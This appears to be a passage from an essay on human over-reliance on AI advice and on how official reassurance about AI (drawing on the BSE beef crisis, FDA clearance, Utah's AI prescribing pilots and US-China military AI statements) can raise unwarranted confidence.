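Participants' behaviour in the 1993 experiment is hard to explain entirely as good judgement. Some of those in the constant-reliability condition had automation that was consistently poor, and people who check less only when a system deserves it should have monitored it closely. But participants also had to steer an aircraft, and it may have been sensible to put that first. To show that they made a mistake, researchers would need to work out the best way to divide attention among the three tasks and compare it with what participants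 did.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

The proportion of advice that people follow is a poor measure of how well they use it, because it mixes good decisions with bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure the two separately. Each participant makes a decision alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell which of them she relied on, so the researchers count only cases where exactly one of them was right at first:

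- Relative AI reliance, the measure from the certificate experiment, is the number of cases in which she switched to the AI's correct answer, divided by the number in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of cases in which she kept her own correct answer, divided by the number in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance.

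In an invented example, four insurance clerks each decide whether 100 claims are fraudulent. Each clerk gets 70 right alone, and the AI gets 80 right. Each clerk disagrees with the AI on 30 claims, of which the AI is right on about 20 and the clerk on about 10.

| Clerk | Follows correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 80 |
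| Never follows the AI | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 75 |
| Can often tell who is right | 15 of 20 (75%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 83 |

The coin-tosser follows the AI in 15 of the 30 disagreements and the discerning clerk follows it in 17, so counting how often each follows advice would make them look almost the same. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and only the discerning clerk meets that standard.

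When there are only two possible answers, adding the two percentages gives a quick test of whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Anyone who switches at random will score about 100%, however often she switches. The first three clerks score exactly 100%, and the discerning clerk scores 155%.

This test changes how we interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They gave 200 people advice from an AI and asked them to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI most. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong.

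| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Total | 101.5% | 108.3% |
| Average trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People without explanations switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% of wrong advice that people rejected as a sign that they could recognise it, but people rejected correct advice almost as often, so they were mostly reluctant to change their minds. Explanations helped a little by getting people to accept more of the correct advice, although the improvement was only borderline statistically significant. Trust was almost the same with and without explanations, so a researcher with only the questionnaire would have missed the difference in behaviour.

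### What workers say they do

Outside the laboratory, most evidence about people using AI output unchecked comes from surveys. In one by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. Both figures include everyone who gave an answer other than "never" when asked how often they had done this.

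| At work, how often have you... | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Put less effort into work, knowing you can rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |

The figures appear to cover only employees who use AI, so the shares of all workers would be lower. They also count people rather than pieces of work, so the 66% includes both an accountant who once pasted in an unchecked paragraph and one who never checks anything. The same figure could therefore come from a workplace where people check nearly all AI output or one where they check almost none. The survey also doesn't separate low-stakes uses, such as a birthday message, from high-stakes ones, such as a tax return.

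The 56% doesn't show that AI makes work worse, because people also make mistakes without AI and the question didn't cover whether they now make more. Among employees in organisations that use AI, 58% thought it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, and 10% thought it had reduced them. These are opinions, and people who don't check AI output can't judge its accuracy well. Gillespie and colleagues also suspect that people underreport careless use.

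Employees who felt more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31, which fits the theory that complacency depends on attention. Strain may leave people with less time to check AI output, but the survey can't rule out other explanations, such as careless use of AI creating problems that cause strain.

### Endoscopists without their AI

Relying on AI may also affect how well people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The doctors then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared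 the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than before. The share fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the software caused the fall, the doctors missed growths in some patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

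The comparison over time was not randomised, however, so something else may have changed. The doctors were busier, since the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the software's help, they found adenomas less often than before they started using it, which would be surprising if the patients and working conditions had stayed the same. But doctors who had got used to looking where the software pointed might do worse both with it and without it.

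The study didn't measure trust or where the doctors looked, so it can't show that overtrust was responsible. A stronger test would give the software to a random half of doctors and later compare how both halves perform without it. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so a change in habits seems more likely to me than a loss of ability. Habits may also be easier to restore.

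### Deciding before seeing the advice

A good remedy makes people reject more wrong advice without an equal increase in how much correct advice they reject. Many studies can't show whether a remedy does this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a separate measure of over-reliance and only 8 reported one of under-reliance. A remedy that made people reject AI advice more often, whether right or wrong, would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance.

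Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" among the remedies that have helped. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept a system's advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and companies may hesitate to sell a product that customers dislike.

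Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. Suppose a user needs five minutes to decide a case alone and one minute to decide it by reading the AI's advice. A hundred cases would then take 500 minutes without the AI and 100 with it. Requiring the user to decide first every time would raise the total to 600 minutes, more than working without the AI. Requiring it in a random tenth of cases would bring the total to only 150 minutes, but it would protect the other nine-tenths only if people stayed more alert in those cases too.

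Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may also reduce useful reliance, because people who have committed to an answer can be slow to give it up. Everyone in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment decided first, and those who weren't shown explanations accepted the AI's correction less than a third of the time when their first answer was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how much of this reluctance came from deciding first.

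The same problem affects research on over-reliance in general. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants decided on an answer before they saw the advice, because researchers need that first answer to calculate measures like Schemmer and colleagues'. Most chatbot users don't decide on an answer before they ask. If deciding first makes people more careful, these experiments will underestimate how often ordinary users accept wrong answers.

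### Explanations and expressions of doubt

Explanations seem to be better at persuading people to accept an AI's advice than at helping them spot its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, not a significant difference. Explanations did raise the overall share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately, by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But they had a similar effect on how often people followed correct and incorrect advice, so the gain doesn't show that people got better at telling the two apart. If most of the advice was correct, people would produce the same gain by following more advice of every kind.

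A system can also show users a statement of uncertainty. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a language model's answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with the model's reasoning, which ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. People accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning expressed certainty, 84% when it expressed doubt and 91% when it expressed neither.

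The answers appear to have been correct in every case, although the reasoning was sometimes wrong. If so, expressions of doubt led people to reject correct answers and could not have helped them avoid wrong ones. Participants were evidently reading the reasoning, since they accepted 86% of answers when it contained a mistake and 94% when it was sound. But reading it carefully led them to reject some correct answers.

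Doubt is useful only if the system expresses it more often when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time and adds the same warning to every answer. If the warning makes users reject more answers at random, these will include about 49 correct answers for every wrong one. The harm is smaller if users look the answer up instead of discarding it. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged answers better when the doubt a model expressed matched its internal confidence. But Raees and Papangelis list displays of the AI's uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

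Another approach is to adapt the remedy to the user. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether an AI should give supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. This is meant to help people accept correct advice they would otherwise ignore, without persuading those who already trust the system too much. The system has to estimate the user's trust from moment to moment, and a company could use the same estimate to work out when a customer needs persuading.

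### Practice with failures

People might stay alert if they saw a system fail more often. In the 1993 experiment, participants whose automation alternated between more and less reliable were better at noticing its failures, but nobody would make a real system worse for this purpose. It is safer to show people failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process control system. Those who had experienced failures in training checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough.

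Experience with a system is less useful if people can't tell when it has failed. Ventura and colleagues showed participants 15 skin-lesion cases without ever telling them the right diagnosis, and found no evidence that participants' trust became better calibrated over those cases. Training therefore needs to include the correct answers.

The timing of a failure can also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI classify 14 images. Most participants saw a single error, either at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Both the timing and the severity of the error influenced how much people trusted the AI, so two training courses with the same number of failures could leave people with different levels of trust. A company could exploit this by making sure its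 demonstrations end well.

General training in AI may not help much. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 63% of employees with AI training reported using AI complacently or inappropriately, compared with 46% of those without it. A gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often employees used AI, though trained employees were also more likely to evaluate its output regularly. Training may make people overconfident, or confident people may be more likely to sign up for it.

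Employers can also have people do the whole task without AI from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as an established way to prevent complacency and presents a computer model that reproduces the effect. But people lose the AI's help whenever they work without it, which could be serious if the AI is much better than they are. It is also unclear how often they would need to do this. The Polish endoscopists performed nearly half of their examinations without AI after the software arrived, and they still found fewer adenomas in those examinations than they had before it arrived.

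## When official reassurance raises unwarranted confidence

It is harder to get people to check an AI system's output if their government has told them that the system is safe. Official statements about AI could therefore do harm even when the officials mean well. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. When officials say that AI is safe or well governed, people trust it more.
2. Officials often say this to get more people to use AI, not because anyone has shown that it is safe.
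3. People take such statements to cover more than anyone checked.
4. People who trust a system more check it less.

If all four premises are true, official statements can leave people more confident than the evidence justifies and less likely to catch mistakes. The premise about motives matters least, because even a sincere official can mislead people who think she is claiming more than she knows.

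### Do people believe governments about AI?

Official reassurance works only on people who believe it, and in some countries that may not be many. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly in 2025, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54%. Singapore had the highest share at 81%, although a chart description on the same page gives 91%. Americans already had doubts in 2018, when 26% of the 2,000 surveyed for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies.

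Low trust weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it. If 31% of American adults believed a misleading statement, that would be more than 80 million people. People may also believe what a government says about a particular system without trusting it to regulate AI. For example, someone may think Congress is too slow to regulate AI and still accept a health agency's word about a scanner. And people who doubt their government may doubt the alternatives more. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even respondents with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government to private authority over AI.

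People who expect good regulation think better of AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a survey of people in member countries on whether government agencies would achieve six aims when using AI, such as cutting costs and treating people fairly. The roughly 42% who thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more of the six aims, on average, than otherwise similar people who did not. This difference was larger than for any other opinion about government in the analysis.

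The survey can't show that belief in regulation causes the optimism. People who expected their country to reduce greenhouse gas emissions were also more confident in government AI, by 0.39 aims, although cutting emissions doesn't make software fairer. Some people probably think well of their government in general, and official statements may have little to do with their optimism about AI.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a real government's assurance about an AI system makes people trust it more. Such an experiment could settle the question by showing the assurance to a random half of participants and comparing how much each half trusted the system. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested the effect of news about AI on 1,491 Americans, but news is not an official assurance. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and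 Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, but the messages were neither official nor about safety.

The closest experiment on official reassurance is about vaccines, and it counts against the idea that reassurance raises confidence. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Vague, reassuring descriptions did not make people more willing to take it, and they led to less trust in the health authorities and more belief in conspiracy theories than frank descriptions did.

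Official reassurance probably raises trust in AI among people who already trust the government, but nobody has shown by how much. A vague statement could have no effect on people who don't trust the government, or could even make them distrust a safe system.

### Trust as a means to adoption

Governments have openly said they want people to trust AI because they want people to use it. The legal scholar Jerome De Cooman quotes several examples from the European Union in *‘I trust you because you distrust AI’* (2025). In a 2020 White Paper, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and proposed an "ecosystem of trust" that "should give citizens the confidence to take up AI applications". The EU's AI Act later listed promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI among its purposes, along with protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The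 British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, similarly called trust "a critical driver for AI adoption".

The OECD counts both public resistance and delay in adopting AI among the risks of AI in government. It suggests better communication could help reduce scepticism. But it also recommends safeguards and gives reasons for caution, including a Dutch scandal in which a government algorithm led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families.

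These documents show that governments have a motive to reassure people, but not how often governments call AI safe before anyone has good evidence that it is. Finding out would require collecting official statements and checking what evidence existed when each was made.

It is reasonable to want people to use AI, because too little trust also leads to deaths and financial losses. At the rates Waymo reports, average human drivers have about 31 more crashes with injuries than its cars do over every 10 million miles. An official who persuaded nervous passengers in Los Angeles to ride in a Waymo instead of driving themselves might prevent some of those injuries. Officials were also right to try to change the minds of parents who refused the MMR vaccine.

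This reply justifies publicising good evidence, but not saying whatever raises trust. As in the Bayes example about certifiers, an official who would call a system safe whether or not it was gives the public no evidence by doing so. Motive matters because a ministry whose goal is adoption has a reason to issue the same statement in both cases.

### What people think approval covers

Many Americans overestimate what it means for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug. *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) surveyed 2,944 adults and found that 39% thought the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are wrong, because the FDA can approve a drug with a small benefit or serious side effects if it judges that the benefits outweigh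 the harms.

The survey was part of a randomised trial, which showed that a short explanation of what approval leaves uncertain could help. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one known to reduce heart attacks and the other known only to lower cholesterol. They also chose between a new heartburn drug and an older one with a longer safety record. Some read the explanation before choosing, and some of these also got advice on what to choose.

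| | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug known to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The advice made no difference once people had the explanation. Officials can therefore correct a misunderstanding without telling people what to do, although nearly half of those who read the explanation still chose the newer heartburn drug. The choices were hypothetical, and patients may behave differently with a doctor present.

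Misunderstandings could be worse for medical AI, because most of it reaches American patients through clearance, a lighter process than drug approval. The maker usually has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had let onto the market. For 126 of them, the published evidence came only from past data, not from following new patients. American rules forbid companies to present clearance as official approval, so regulators evidently expect people to confuse the two. There seems to be no survey of what patients think clearance of an AI device means.

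In Europe, many products carry a CE mark, by which the maker declares that they meet EU rules. De Cooman describes how this system failed with breast implants. The maker used industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that EU law required, and about 400,000 women worldwide were affected. A German certification body had assessed the maker's quality system but had not tested the implants. A patient who saw the mark could easily have assumed that someone had tested them.

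Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk AI generally assess their own systems, unless the AI is used for biometric identification or is part of a product that already needs outside checks. A CE mark on hiring software could therefore mean only that the company judged its own product compliant. De Cooman thinks outside certification is better than self-assessment, but warns that certifiers depend on fees from the companies they assess.

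### Checking by voters

The experiments on certificates and complacency give some support to the premise that people who trust a system check it less. Official reassurance could also weaken public pressure for regulation, which is another kind of check. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulating AI. If messages about safety had the same effect, assuring people that AI is well governed could make it harder to pass the laws needed to govern it well.

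The effect of official reassurance may depend on whom it leads people to trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restrictions on AI, while people who trusted the government were more supportive of regulation. A statement that raises confidence in regulators might therefore increase support for giving them more power. The survey shows only that these opinions are correlated, so it can't predict the effect of any particular statement.

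### British beef

The British government's response to BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a well-documented case of official reassurance going wrong. Government scientists identified this fatal brain disease of cattle in November 1986. In February 1989, a working party led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong. That November, the government banned from human food the brain, spinal cord and other cattle parts most likely to carry the infection.

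In May 1990, scientists reported that a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which raised fears that BSE could spread to other species through food. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The government's chief medical officer announced that everyone could eat beef safely. Nobody was known to have caught BSE from beef, but this was weak evidence that beef was safe, because brain diseases of this kind can take many years to appear.

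On 20 March 1996, the government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

A British public inquiry into BSE (mad cow disease), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the danger turned out to be real, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

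The case supports the third and fourth premises in an unexpected way, because some of the people who read too much into the reassurance were responsible for food safety. The inquiry found that for years people cited the Southwood report as scientific certainty rather than provisional opinion, and lost sight of its warning. The government also failed to tell the people carrying out its precautions that human lives might depend on this work. According to the inquiry, the widespread belief that BSE did not threaten people made enforcement less rigorous. In 1995, inspectors found carcasses with pieces of spinal cord that should have been removed.

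Reassurance can't be blamed for all the deaths. The first ten patients had probably eaten infected beef before the ban of November 1989, so Gummer's burger came too late to affect them. Nobody knows how many later infections stricter enforcement would have prevented.

The officials' defenders can also argue that the ban had removed most of the danger by 1990, and that a panic would have ruined farmers for little benefit. But if beef was safe because of the ban, the government could have said that it was safe as long as slaughterhouses removed the dangerous parts. This would have been about as reassuring, and slaughterhouse workers would have known why removing those parts mattered.

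Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, which was later given to a separate agency. Many governments now have a similar conflict of interest over AI. As the OECD notes, they buy, use and develop AI systems as well as regulating them. An official who vouches for a government's AI may therefore be vouching for her own department's project.

### What candour does to trust

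Officials may avoid mentioning uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as the unemployment rate, given either as a single number, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

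People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and the source. The verbal warnings caused most of the loss, while ranges had little effect. An official who says an AI system gave safe answers "between 66% and 82%" of the time may therefore lose less trust than one who gives a single figure and adds that it is uncertain. But few readers would be harmed by a slightly wrong unemployment rate, and they might react more strongly to uncertainty about a program that reads their medical scans.

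In a higher-stakes case, Petersen and colleagues found that frank information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. An official who cares only about immediate uptake therefore has a reason to keep quiet about drawbacks, while one who will need people's trust later has a reason to mention them.

If a vaccine has serious drawbacks, it makes sense for people to be less willing to take it, so the fall in willingness isn't necessarily a failure of communication. Trust that reflects those drawbacks is more likely to be warranted. But if the vaccine would still save many lives, people may overreact, and some may die as a result. Officials can reduce this danger by describing the risk of refusing the vaccine as frankly as the risk of taking it. Likewise, a warning about an AI screening program's errors is incomplete unless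 it also gives the error rate of doctors who work without the program.

### Writing and judging an official message

Suppose a health ministry wants to tell the public about Birch, the invented assistant whose safe answers fell from 85 in 100 to 75. It could announce that Birch "meets high standards of safety". Or it could publish this:

> An independent auditor checked 100 of Birch's answers to health questions this year and found that 75 were safe to follow, down from 85 last year. The true share is probably between 66% and 82%. The auditor did not test questions about children, or conversations longer than one question. We do not recommend using Birch to decide on treatment. We will review this advice if the company changes the model, or if at least 95 answers in the next sample of 100 are safe.

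This message names the auditor and what it tested, so readers can't easily mistake a check of short answers for a check of everything. It also gives the result, its uncertainty, and what the auditor left out. In the last sentence, the ministry commits to a standard before seeing the next result, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

Readers can judge any official message by asking what the officials would have said if the test had gone badly. In Birch's case, a bad result would have changed the numbers but not necessarily the phrase "high standards of safety." A detailed message can still mislead, for example if the ministry chose an easy test, so it also helps to know who picked the questions.

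### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

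The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI. It bars Nolla from suggesting in its advertising that the state endorses its technology, and from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

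Many people will never see this disclaimer, and Bruce's headline says that Utah "approves" the pilot. The state did approve a trial of the AI, but Schwartz and Woloshin's results suggest that many readers will think the state approved the AI itself.

The office has been less careful elsewhere. On its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an earlier pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, it says the system could save clinicians work "while maintaining the same safety and quality standards patients expect". The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* that the board strongly recommended suspending it.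 A patient who had read only the office's page would not have known that most of the board objected. The *Frequently Asked Questions* list both protecting the public and fostering innovation among the office's aims, the kind of double role that caused problems over beef.

Staged oversight is still much better than a promise alone, because a bad system can fail it. In another Utah pilot, described by the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to the pharmacy. To pass, the AI must match the physician's judgment more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed after the prescriptions are sent, with a threshold of 99%.

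| AI's true rate of disagreement with physicians | Chance of passing the first stage |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 5% | Less than 1% |

Passing is therefore evidence that the AI usually agrees with physicians. It is weaker evidence of safety, because a physician who sees the AI's decision first may accept a mistake, and because some disagreements matter far more than others. Rare harms could also go unnoticed. If none of Nolla's first 500 patients suffered serious harm, the 3/*n* rule would still allow a rate of up to six in 1,000. The short list of skin treatments probably does more to prevent a disaster than the reviews do.

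### A promise about military AI

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that the agreement covered "any military decisions" by AI, and later that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The second promise is much narrower, since it would allow AI to launch smaller attacks alone.

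*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither country has explained how the agreement will work. China's part of the promise was not new, since *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) had already reported similar language in coverage of the leaders' talks in September.

| | Utah's acne pilot | US-China statements |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered | One company's AI and a short list of treatments | "Any" military decision, or only "major" operations |
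| Who checks | Physicians, in three stages | Nobody named |
| What the officials do not vouch for | The company's use of AI | Not stated |
| When it ends | After 12 months, unless extended | Not stated |

The most important gap concerns what "involved" means. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in a day has less than a minute and a half for each, even if she works all 24 hours. Her approvals would satisfy the promise, but the research on complacency gives little reason to expect her to catch the AI's mistakes. Someone who heard that humans would stay in control might imagine a general weighing the evidence for each strike.

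It is unclear how many people the statements reassured. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries reported by Stanford HAI, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27% trusted China. Diplomats also have reason to start with vague promises, since rivals may refuse to sign anything more precise, and a public commitment can give later negotiators something to build on. In September, the two governments had already said they would create a way to contact each other about AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). That promise is easier to check, because outsiders can at least ask whether the channel exists and whether anyone has used it.
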